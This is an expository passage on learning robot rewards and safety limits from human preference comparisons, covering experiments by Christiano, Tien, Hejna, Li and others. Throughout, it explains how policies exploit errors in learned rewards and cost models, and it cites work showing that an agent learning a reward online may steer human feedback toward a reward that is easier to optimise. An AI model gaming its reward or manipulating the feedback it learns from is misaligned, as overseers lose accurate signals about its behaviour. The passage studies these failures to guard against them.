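Five of the eight tasks involved moving a simulated body: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant. In the others, an arm reached for a target or a cart balanced one or two pendulums. The researchers trained each robot with 700 human answers. For comparison, they also trained it with the true reward, and with 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

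With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as with the true reward on all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes a task easier to learn.

The human results are less reliable than the others, because each comes from one training run and one of the researchers supplied the answers for Cheetah and the reaching arm. The true rewards were also simple formulas that a much simpler model could have fitted. Behaviours without a ready formula were a better test. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from what OpenAI described as roughly 900 answers. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from another 800 answers. The researchers gave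 these answers in under an hour for each behaviour.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used 700 answers from the program and averaged the results of five runs for each version.

One version of the method fitted the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information than a choice between two clips. The reason was probably that the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict.

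When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

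### Why a reward can predict choices well and train badly

Suppose a program has correctly learned that *w* = 2 in the mug example, but its two features don't record whether the mug arrives intact. The arm could then throw the mug across the table in two seconds without coming near the seated person.

| Trajectory | Share of the recordings | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | About half | −10 | −10 |
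| Detour | About half | −9 | −9 |
| Throw | 1 in 10,000 | −2 | −100 |

The learned return is wrong by 98 points for the throw and right for everything else. The error averages about 0.01 points over the recordings, and a test on random pairs would almost never reveal it. But a policy that maximises the learned return throws the mug every time, so its regret, the true return it loses by not taking the detour, is 91 points.

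Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low error in the learned reward does not guarantee low regret. The example shows why, since training made throws 10,000 times as common as they were in the recordings and so multiplied the average error by 10,000. A small enough error would still be safe, but how small it must be depends on the rarest behaviour the policy could adopt.

### Causal confusion

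The reward model in the example lacks a feature. A reward model can also have all the right information but rely on the wrong part of it. This is called *causal confusion*, and it means that the reward depends on something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour in the data.

Tien, He and colleagues studied this on simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They took a well-trained policy, replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality. A program compared every pair by the true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. The researchers fitted a neural reward model to these comparisons, tested it on pairs from 60 other trajectories, and used it to train a new policy.

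| Task | Pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. For feeding, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one scored 124.

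The reaching arm folded itself up and spun very fast. In the recordings, higher joint speeds were weakly correlated with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model picked up this correlation. Few recordings showed an arm spinning at full speed, so the data contained almost no evidence against it. In the feeding task, nearly every recording showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

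More comparisons of the same kind did not reliably help. As their number rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%. For the reaching arm, however, the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43 even though the reward model's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, so choosing a reward by accuracy alone would have led to the worse one.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy without that information still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on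 the true reward, so sensors that are adequate for controlling a robot may not provide enough information to learn its reward.

A program labeled the comparisons, and the noise-based recordings may be less varied than those from a robot in ordinary use. But human labels would probably make the results worse. When Tien and colleagues simulated raters who sometimes err, the reward models remained highly accurate while the policies performed much worse.

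### Fresh comparisons

One remedy is to show people clips of the policy's current behavior. Once the mug arm starts throwing, the next clips include throws, and a few comparisons are enough to lower the score for throwing.

Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the program compare them with one another and with the earlier recordings, then updated the reward and the policy. They repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

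This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 results, which include a similar reaching task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which make it easier to tell which moment people liked, and three networks instead of one. They also fitted their reward from scratch, while Tien and colleagues began with one that was already wrong. Neither study tests these differences separately, so it is safer to say that fresh comparisons are necessary in many tasks than that they are sufficient.

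Asking people for comparisons during training also carries a risk, because the policy's behaviour determines which clips they judge. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found that an agent that learns a reward while optimising it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to optimise. In the mug example, the best possible return is −8 if *w* = 1 and −9 if *w* = 2. An arm that planned far enough ahead could gain a point by avoiding behaviour that would lead people to reveal that *w* = 2. The 2017 loop gives the policy no direct incentive to do this, because each update treats the current reward as fixed.

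### Staying close to known behaviour

Engineers can also discourage the policy from moving far from behaviour that people have judged. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = learned return − β × (distance from known behaviour).

A larger β protects the policy better from errors in the reward but leaves it less room to improve. The result also depends on how the program measures distance. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the policy's behaviour from the original recordings and used its output as the penalty. They tried four values of β, from 0.01 to 10, and the policies got worse. Reinforcement learning had exploited errors in this second network as well as in the reward network.

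A simpler measure of distance has worked on a physical robot. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) started with policies that steer a robot using camera images. For each image, they drew four possible paths, including the one the robot had taken. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs, choosing the safer or more appropriate one, which produced more than 1.1 million comparisons. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons, then trained each policy to choose high-reward paths, with a penalty based on the squared distance between its path and the original policy's.

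On a four-legged robot, this raised the rate of reaching the goal by 35.6 percentage points on average, compared with policies trained to copy the recorded paths. Collisions and human interventions fell by 80%. Training the policies to copy the path that won the most comparisons, without a reward model, gave smaller improvements of 28.9 points and 46%.

The distance is a fixed formula, so training can't exploit errors in it. But the study compares complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Each decision also covered only a short path from one image, which gave the policy fewer ways to reach unfamiliar situations during training.

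### Asking for reasons

Causal confusion arises partly because a comparison doesn't reveal why the person made it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to each answer, such as "because it avoids collisions". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a vector φ and the task description into a vector θ. The reward is the product φ · θ. A language model turns the reason into a third vector ψ, and the program splits φ into two parts:

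φ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder.

The part along ψ represents what the person mentioned, and the remainder represents everything else. During training, the reward from the part along ψ has to explain the person's choice. One version also pushes the rewards from the two trajectories' remainders to be equal, so that other differences between the trajectories can't account for the choice.

The researchers tested this with simulated arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could get every training answer right by colour alone. They then swapped the colours. A model trained on ordinary comparisons from both tasks was 60% accurate on picking and 82% on placing, while ReCouPLe reached 82% and 94%. ReCouPLe still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the answers came with reasons.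 Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often in the swapped scenes.

Training on more tasks also helped. With camera images as input, a reward model trained only on picking was right 17% of the time after the swap, because it usually followed colour. Adding three more tasks raised this to 53% without any reasons, because the tasks linked colour and size in opposite ways. With reasons, ReCouPLe raised it to 96%. In one of the four tasks without images, however, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than ordinary comparisons.

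A program supplied all the answers and reasons, and it always gave the true reason. People may instead give whatever reason is easiest to put into words. If someone rejects a clip because the arm felt threatening but says it was slow, this method would push the reward model towards speed.

### Online training, offline training and planning

The 2017 loop uses *online* training, in which the robot keeps trying new behaviour and people judge some of it. This is easy in simulation, but Torne and colleagues consider algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour too wasteful to be practical on a physical robot. They suggest working in batches instead. The robot runs its latest policy for a while, people compare the recordings, and the engineers retrain the reward model and the policy before the next batch. People don't have to be available all the time, but the policy can exploit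 an error in the reward until the batch ends.

*Offline* training uses a fixed set of recordings and comparisons. The robot doesn't act during training, so it can't break anything. But nobody sees how the new policy handles an unfamiliar situation until the robot meets one, and there are no new comparisons to correct the reward. Offline algorithms therefore depend heavily on keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Pretrained reward models such as Robometer, from Liang and colleagues, can score new recordings without new human comparisons, but the policy can then exploit errors in those models.

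A planner can use the reward function without training a policy. It uses equations or a learned model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores the predicted trajectories with the reward function, and carries out the sequence with the highest score. Sadigh and colleagues used their learned driving rewards this way. If a new answer changes *w*, the mug arm can take a different route on its next attempt without further practice.

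Planning has the same problem with unfamiliar behaviour, since a planner whose search includes throwing the mug will choose to throw it. Engineers can limit the search, for example to small variations on trajectories that people have compared. But planning needs accurate predictions, which are much easier to get for a car on an open road than for an arm folding cloth.

### Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

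Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do not learn a reward function. They use Knox and colleagues' regret model but avoid its computationally demanding search for the best behaviour under every candidate reward.

The key is a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the robot gets a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions varied. The best policy π\* then satisfies

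π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α), or equivalently A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s),

where A\* is the optimal advantage, the negative of the regret for one step. The program can therefore replace the advantage in the regret model with the policy's own action probabilities. Without discounting, this gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [Σ_A log π(a | s) − Σ_B log π(a | s)])),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Fitting this formula to people's answers trains the policy in a single stage, with no reinforcement learning.

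Suppose α = 1 and two clips of the mug arm start in the same state and last two steps. The policy would choose the actions in clip A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and those in clip B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the person chooses A, training makes the actions in A more likely relative to those in B.

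This procedure recovers the best policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret model, but with limited answers it has the same weakness as a learned reward. Suppose the policy moves half of its first-step probability to a third action that no clip shows, such as throwing the mug. The products fall to 0.15 and 0.1, but the prediction is still 0.6, so the policy fits the answers as well as it did before the change.

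Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, when the answer is A, the loss is 0.91 for the original policy and 1.13 for the policy that sometimes throws. The fitted policy then favours recorded actions, whether or not people liked them, over unseen ones.

### How well the direct method works

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. They compared it with a two-stage method that fits a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning. A program labeled the comparisons according to the regret model. With 10,000 comparisons and direct measurements of the scene, their method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Their method used 2.1 million parameters instead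 of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

The direct method's lead was larger when the program compared every possible pair of clips. For 2,500 clips that is about 3.1 million comparisons, far more than a person could make. The researchers also tried 100 or 500 real human answers on four datasets of simulated walking. To get enough comparisons, they first trained a network to predict the person's choices between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. The direct method beat the two-stage one on three datasets but scored 48 against 72 on the fourth. The researchers suspect that the person who labelled that dataset followed fixed rules that don't fit the regret model.

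Later methods also train policies on pairs without fitting a reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning. In *FlowPRO* (2026), the pairs come from corrections. When a robot makes a mistake, the operator rewinds the robot to just before the error, restores the scene using a saved image, and demonstrates the correct behavior. The mistake becomes the rejected trajectory and the demonstration becomes the preferred one. Because both start from the same state, comparing them shows directly which actions to change.

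### What an explicit reward is good for

A robot can't easily practise behaviour outside the recordings without a reward function to score it. In the backflip experiment, the reward model scored all of Hopper's simulated practice, although people had judged only a small part of it. Contrastive preference learning has no reward model to score new behaviour, so it benefits less when simulated practice is easy to generate.

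A reward is also easier to move to another robot. "Stay 30 cm away from people" means the same for an arm with five joints as for one with seven, but action probabilities learned on one arm are useless on the other. Engineers can also examine a reward. Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward changed with each input and found the small bonus for speed that was making their arm spin.

Lin and Brown found two problems with adding a learned reward to the reward for a new task. The result was very sensitive to the weight on each reward, and the learned reward also contained preferences about the old task that conflicted with the new one.

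### Peeling with a knife

Work on real robots often combines the two approaches, using a learned reward to choose which demonstrations the robot should copy most closely. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Peel with a Knife* with a seven-jointed arm that peels fruit and vegetables. A good peel is easy to recognise, but it depends on thickness, length and smoothness, which are hard to combine in a formula.

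The researchers steered the arm with a hand controller to collect 50 demonstrations on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, each a single stroke of the knife. They trained a first policy to imitate these demonstrations. One expert then scored strokes instead of comparing them in pairs, giving each stroke an overall score from 0 to 9 and each half-second of it one of six thickness labels. A reward model trained on these scores ranked more than 90% of new pairs in the same order as the expert.

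The researchers kept the policy fixed and trained a second network to make small corrections to its actions. This network also learned to imitate the demonstrations, but each step was weighted in proportion to exp(βr), so steps with a higher reward r counted more. The table gives results from five attempts per method. A score above 3 counts as a success.

| Training | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
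|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Corrections, full reward | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Corrections, thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Corrections, overall score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Corrections weighted by offline reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 2.6 |

The higher success rates amount to two more good apple peels and one more good potato peel, which could be luck. The large rise in average scores is better evidence of improvement. The method in the bottom row used the same reward model as the successful method, but weighted each step by an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour. It failed every time, so an accurate reward was not enough here either.

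Staying close to the first policy mattered just as much. When the researchers adjusted that policy directly instead of adding corrections, success fell to 0% on apples and 40% on potatoes. The drawback of staying close is that the robot learns only from strokes a person has demonstrated and cannot practise a better one.

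## Learning safety limits from comparisons

A learned reward weighs safety against other goals, so enough speed can make up for any amount of danger. People who say that a robot must be safe often mean that certain behaviour is unacceptable however much time it saves. To learn such a rule, a program has to find out which of two clips is safer and also at what point behaviour becomes unacceptable.

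### Penalties and limits

Suppose a program has correctly learned that *w* = 2 in the mug example, and the table is now cluttered. One route takes 9 seconds, 4 of them within 30 cm of the seated person. The only route that stays farther away takes 20 seconds. The returns are −17 and −20, so the arm takes the close route, accepting an 8-point penalty for closeness to save 11 seconds. The arm would take the long route if *w* were above 2.75, but with any finite penalty it would still choose the close route if the safe one were long enough. Even with *w* = 10, the arm would come close to the person if the detour took more than 49 seconds.

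A limit needs a second number for each state and action, a cost *c* that the program keeps apart from the reward. The *constrained decision problem* is then to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For the mug arm, the reward could be −1 per second and the cost 1 for each second within 30 cm. With d = 0, the arm takes the 20-second route, and it would still do so if that route took 200 seconds.

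Training algorithms often enforce the limit with a penalty called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the policy's average cost is above d and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is below d. On the cluttered table, the multiplier would climb past 2.75 and the arm would switch routes. On a table where the detour took 40 seconds, it would climb past 7.75, so a penalty learned on the first table and then fixed would be too small on the second.

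The limit applies to the average cost across attempts, so it can permit some very bad ones. An arm that keeps its distance nine times out of ten and spends 40 seconds near the person the tenth time has an average cost of 4, which satisfies d = 4. If costs can't be negative, a robot meets a limit of zero only if it has no chance of making an unsafe attempt. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, call a limit of zero a hard constraint and a higher one a soft constraint.

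### Why comparisons don't reveal the limit

Costs can be as difficult to write by hand as rewards. Chirra and colleagues point out that the formula for a self-driving car would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. An engineer might instead ask people which of two trajectories is safer, and use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a cost function that gives the safer one the lower cost.

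The table shows two cost functions for the same three trajectories. The last two columns give the probability that a person would call each trajectory safe if the limit were 4.

| Trajectory | Cost, version 1 | Cost, version 2 | Called safe, version 1 | Called safe, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| G | 2 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| H | 4 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Both versions predict the same choices, because the cost differences between trajectories are the same in both. People pick F over G with probability 0.88 and F over H with probability 0.98. No number of comparisons between these trajectories can distinguish the two versions, just as comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. But in version 1 all three trajectories are within the limit, while in version 2 only F is.

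The missing information is how each trajectory compares with the limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, get it by also asking people whether each trajectory is safe. They treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly at the limit. If that trajectory has a learned cost of zero, then

P(trajectory called safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ)),

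where Ĉ is the learned cost, which is positive for trajectories over the limit. The probabilities in the table come from this formula. If someone calls H safe, that one answer favours version 1 by about ten to one. The engineer doesn't need to know d, because people's labels already contain it.

However, people may disagree about what is safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues had two people label the same clips from a car-racing game. One mostly accepted driving at the very edge of the road, while the other marked it unsafe or skipped the question. The car trained on the more lenient answers approached the edge slightly more often.

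### When a few attempts do most of the harm

A cost model can rank every pair of trajectories correctly and label each one correctly as safe or unsafe, yet still make a policy that breaks the limit appear to meet it. Suppose the limit on average cost is 4, and nine trajectories in ten cost 2 while the tenth costs 42. The average is 6, so the policy breaks the limit. Measured from the limit, the true costs are −2 and 38. If the model gets the −2 right but gives the tenth trajectory a cost of 5 instead of 38, it still labels that trajectory unsafe and ranks it worst. But the average learned cost is −1.3, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

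Li and colleagues argue that this pattern is common. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in danger of hitting another, so costs tend to have a *heavy tail*, with a few attempts far worse than the rest. A Bradley-Terry model can fit the comparisons well without learning how much worse those attempts are. If it assigns two attempts costs of −2 and 5, it already predicts that people will pick the better one 99.9% of the time, and raising the 5 to 38 would hardly improve the fit. In a sample of 5,000 trajectories from one navigation task, the learned costs were spread fairly symmetrically while the true costs had a long tail, though Li and colleagues did not prove that the model always underestimates the tail.

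Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width δ just above the limit. The usual loss for a trajectory that people call unsafe is −log σ(Ĉ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). They replace it with

−log σ(Ĉ − δ),

so that the loss stays large until the learned cost is well above zero. With δ = 1 and a learned cost of 1, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69, and the strength with which training pushes the cost upwards rises from 0.27 to 0.50.

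The complete method, PbCRL, adds this loss to the ordinary comparison loss. Another term encourages predicted costs to vary, because reinforcement learning is slow when all costs are similar. The cost model learns first from stored trajectories, then from a smaller number of new labels during policy training. During this second stage, the program also adjusts δ to bring the share of trajectories that the model classifies as unsafe closer to the share in the labels.

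### What the dead zone guarantees

Li and colleagues proved that if training starts from the same point with the same step size, the loss with the dead zone always gives an unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost than the ordinary loss does. The learned costs therefore have a heavier tail. The proof assumes that each trajectory's cost is a separate number that only the safety loss changes. In practice, one neural network produces all the costs and is also trained on the other two parts of the loss.

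The dead zone may not make the tail heavy enough, because under the assumptions of the proof it raises the learned cost of any trajectory by less than δ. In the example with ten attempts, a dead zone of 1 would raise the worst learned cost from 5 to less than 6, and the policy would still seem acceptable. The dead zone can also be too wide. In the experiments, δ = 0.1 helped only a little, δ = 1 worked best, and δ = 2 made the robot too cautious.

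A second theorem shows that training converges to a policy that is locally optimal under the learned constraint. It assumes that the loss is smooth, that the cost model settles into a stable solution, and that the cost model learns faster than the policy, which learns faster than the multiplier. The theorem doesn't show that the learned constraint matches what people meant.

### How well it worked

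The main test used six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a small robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press a button while avoiding obstacles. Each collision added one point to the cost, and each attempt lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives each method's average cost, with its average return in brackets. RLSF is Chirra and colleagues' method.

| Task | Cost limit | Trained on true costs | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
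|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

PbCRL kept the average cost below the limit on all three tasks, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model exceeded it by 20% to 35%. Better judgement of individual trajectories does not explain the difference, because on the button task the ordinary model was slightly more accurate (82% compared with 80%), yet its policy had 13 more collisions per attempt.

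The other three tasks limited the speed of walking and running robots. PbCRL again stayed below the limit on all three. The ordinary model exceeded the limit on two, but stayed within it on the third and earned a higher return there than PbCRL. In two simulated driving tasks, PbCRL stayed within the limit and the ordinary model did not.

These policies meet the benchmark's definition of safe, but a robot with an average cost of 18.5 still hits something about 18 times per attempt. On the push task, the average cost was only 0.1 below the limit and varied by about 3 points between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

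The labels were also better than a real project could expect. A program generated them from the true costs without errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noise-free feedback. The stored trajectories came from a robot trained on the true costs, which would be impossible if the cost function were unknown. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people took three to five seconds to compare each pair of short clips. At that rate, the 20,000 queries used for each task would take 17 to 28 hours, and longer trajectories would take more time.

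When the researchers left out the last 2,000 of those queries and trained only on the stored trajectories, the average cost rose to 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the push task, both above the limit.

### Labels that err towards caution

RLSF, which has low returns in the table, tends to overestimate danger. Li and colleagues group it with Bradley-Terry methods, but Chirra and colleagues, who proposed it, don't ask for comparisons. Their evaluator watches a trajectory and labels each segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. They assume that every state-action pair is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1, and that the engineer knows the limit d.

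The natural model multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe to get the probability that the segment is safe. For long segments, this product can become so small that training is unstable. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. The program assigns the step a cost of 1 if that share is below one half.

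Suppose the robot arm lifts the mug in ten segments and swings too close to the person in six of them. The lift appears in four safe segments and six unsafe ones, so the program wrongly classes it as unsafe. The close swing never appears in a safe segment, so the program can't class it as safe. The program therefore errs only by classing safe behavior as unsafe, so a policy that satisfies the limit under the learned cost also satisfies it under the true cost.

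This is a stronger result than a heavier tail gives, but it holds only if the evaluator makes no mistakes, every state appears in the feedback, and the classifier reaches its ideal solution. A neural network has to extrapolate to unlabelled states, and it can classify a dangerous one as safe.

The guarantee makes the robot too cautious. Raising the limit to compensate improved the return in one task, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which the engineer can't calculate without the true cost. Shorter segments also help, and single-step labels eliminate the overestimate. When Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in their own goal task, with a limit of 40, the robot earned a return of 24.7, compared with 26.2 for the best run with known costs. The return was much lower in the test by Li and colleagues, which had a stricter limit, probably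 because the labels were coarser. They attribute the low return to feedback on whole trajectories.

On seven of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF achieved at least about 80% of the best return obtained with known costs. A program supplied every label. To reduce the number of queries, the software showed the evaluator a trajectory only if it contained enough states unlike those in earlier trajectories. In one test, this method used about 1,950 queries and produced a better policy than 2,000 queries chosen at random or by uncertainty.

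Keeping the cost separate from the reward also meant it could be reused. The researchers learned a cost function with a simple robot that could only turn and move forwards or backwards, leaving out measurements of the robot's own body. They then used it to train a four-legged robot without further feedback. On the goal task, which had a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost function and 40.9 with the true one. Its return was 1.2 with the transferred function and 1.5 with the true one.

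### Giving safety more weight

Some safety methods learn larger penalties instead of a limit. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) assumes that the engineer knows the reward for the task and lacks only the penalties. For the mug arm, the engineer would know that each second subtracts one point but would not know *w*.

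In their method, a person sorts demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The program turns every pair from different groups into a comparison, so 180 demonstrations in three equal groups yield 10,800 comparisons. The person can also say how far apart the groups are, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. To use this, the program subtracts a margin *m* from the score of the better trajectory:

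P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR̄(A) − m) / (exp(βR̄(A) − m) + exp(βR̄(B))),

where R̄ is the average reward per step. A larger margin forces the program to put the two groups further apart to explain the same answer. It tries several sets of margins and keeps the one that best reproduces the gaps the person described. For each feature, it estimates both the size of the penalty and whether there is a penalty at all.

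In a simulated navigation task, the true penalties were 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another. Comparisons alone identified both regions but did not show how much worse the second was. Adding the size of the reward gap between trajectories improved the estimates considerably, but those sizes came from the true rewards, not from a person. In another test, the ranking-based method had to find the point on a running track beyond which a penalty applied. Its mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 69.7 for a method that learned from demonstrations without rankings, and it needed about a sixth of the computing time. The comparison is uneven because only the ranking-based method received demonstrations marked as bad.

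Papadimitriou and Brown call these penalties "soft" constraints. The penalties don't guarantee that the robot will respect a limit. With a penalty of 100 per second, the mug arm would still spend four seconds near the person if the detour took more than 400 seconds longer.

DROPJ, the method of Kazantzidis and colleagues, also gives safety more weight without setting a limit. It labels a preference between two safe clips as 0.75 and a preference for the only safe clip in a pair as 1. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the preferred clip's return is 1.1 points higher, so training doesn't push the returns further apart than that. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so differences in safety come to affect the return more than differences in quality.

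The researchers offer a proof that this puts safety first. The proof shows that safety answers affect the reward model more strongly when its predictions are uncertain. It doesn't show that the resulting penalty outweighs every gain in speed, since small gains can add up over a long drive.

This study did use real people. After 500 answers, the simulated car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences, but it earned a significantly lower return than the version that allowed ties. It slowed down for bends that the other cars took fast. The safety questions added only about half a second to each answer, bringing the average to 7.9 seconds.

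The two people who labelled the clips agreed much more about safety than about quality. Among the questions that both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those where at least one clip was unsafe, and on about 23% of the rest. Their agreement on safety matters because DROPJ depends heavily on those answers. The car still stayed almost entirely off the grass when the researchers altered 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it no longer drove safely when they altered more than about 15% of the answers that involved an unsafe clip.

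A harder version of the game had potholes and other cars, and people named the most serious problem in each pair. Ranking several hazards led to further trade-offs. Giving grass a slightly lower weight than potholes made the learner's car drive on the grass more often to avoid potholes. Lowering the weight on collisions made it hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

### Safety rules that different people share

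People with different aims may still agree about what is dangerous. One person may want the mug quickly and another may want it carried slowly, but neither wants the arm to hit anyone. Lin and Brown studied whether a program can learn this shared rule from people's comparisons without knowing each person's aim, and then apply it to a new task.

They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. Their first theorem gives a condition under which everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one:

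K > 2L × (largest personal reward or penalty per step),

where L is the number of steps. If the mug arm makes 20 decisions and the personal part is at most one point each way, K has to be above 40. Under this condition, a single reward model fitted to unlimited answers from the crowd also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. A person with *w* = 2 doesn't meet the condition, because they would accept some closeness to save time. The theorem therefore covers only rules that nobody in the crowd would trade away.

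Their second theorem shows how a majority can dominate the rest of the ranking. With unlimited answers, the fitted reward ranks trajectories by how often they win against all the others, averaged over the crowd. If one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the whole ranking becomes that group's. A share above

(T − 1) / (N + T)

is always enough. Here T is the number of trajectories. For every pair of trajectories that people disagree about, count how many others the group ranks between them. N is the smallest of these counts. With 100 trajectories and N = 20, the share is 82.5%, and it can never be below one half. This is why a reward learned from a crowd can conflict with a new task.

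Lin and Brown propose combining behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network sorts sets of answers by the preferences they seem to express, and the program learns a policy, or *skill*, for each kind of preference. A higher-level policy then chooses which skill to use from moment to moment, maximising only the reward for the new task. Every skill is learned from people who avoid the same dangers, so switching between skills should also be safe.

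Any combination of skills is safe if each skill is optimal for its learned reward, including in the states where other skills leave the robot, and a safe way to continue exists from those states. If each skill falls short of optimal by at most *e* points and an attempt uses at most *m* skills, the expected number of violations is at most *me*/K. With *e* = 5, *m* = 10 and K = 50, the bound is an average of one violation per attempt. The bound can be very loose because the higher-level policy may switch skills at every step.

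The table shows average results on six simulated tasks. On the task reward scale, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is training with the true safety signal. Violations are relative to training on the task reward alone.

| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from the crowd, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, learned through a reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
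| Combined skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from answers about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the violations and gave better task performance than adding the crowd's reward. It was weakest on a task whose dangerous areas moved between attempts, leaving 7% to 17% of the violations. When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, average scores changed by less than 0.02 for combined skills but worsened by at least 0.1 for added rewards.

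Simple addition was the best method when the answers were about safety alone, so an engineer who can ask people a separate question about safety may not need the more complicated method. That method is more useful for old answers that mix safety with other aims. A program generated all the answers. When the researchers reversed some of them at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so an engineer who watched only the task reward would miss the problem.

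### Hazards that the clips don't show

All these methods depend on dangerous behaviour appearing in the data. Suppose the mug arm has a fault that makes it strike the person in one attempt out of 10,000. If people compare 700 pairs of clips from separate attempts, there is a 13% chance that at least one of the 1,400 clips shows the fault. If none of them shows an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 470, at the 95% confidence level.

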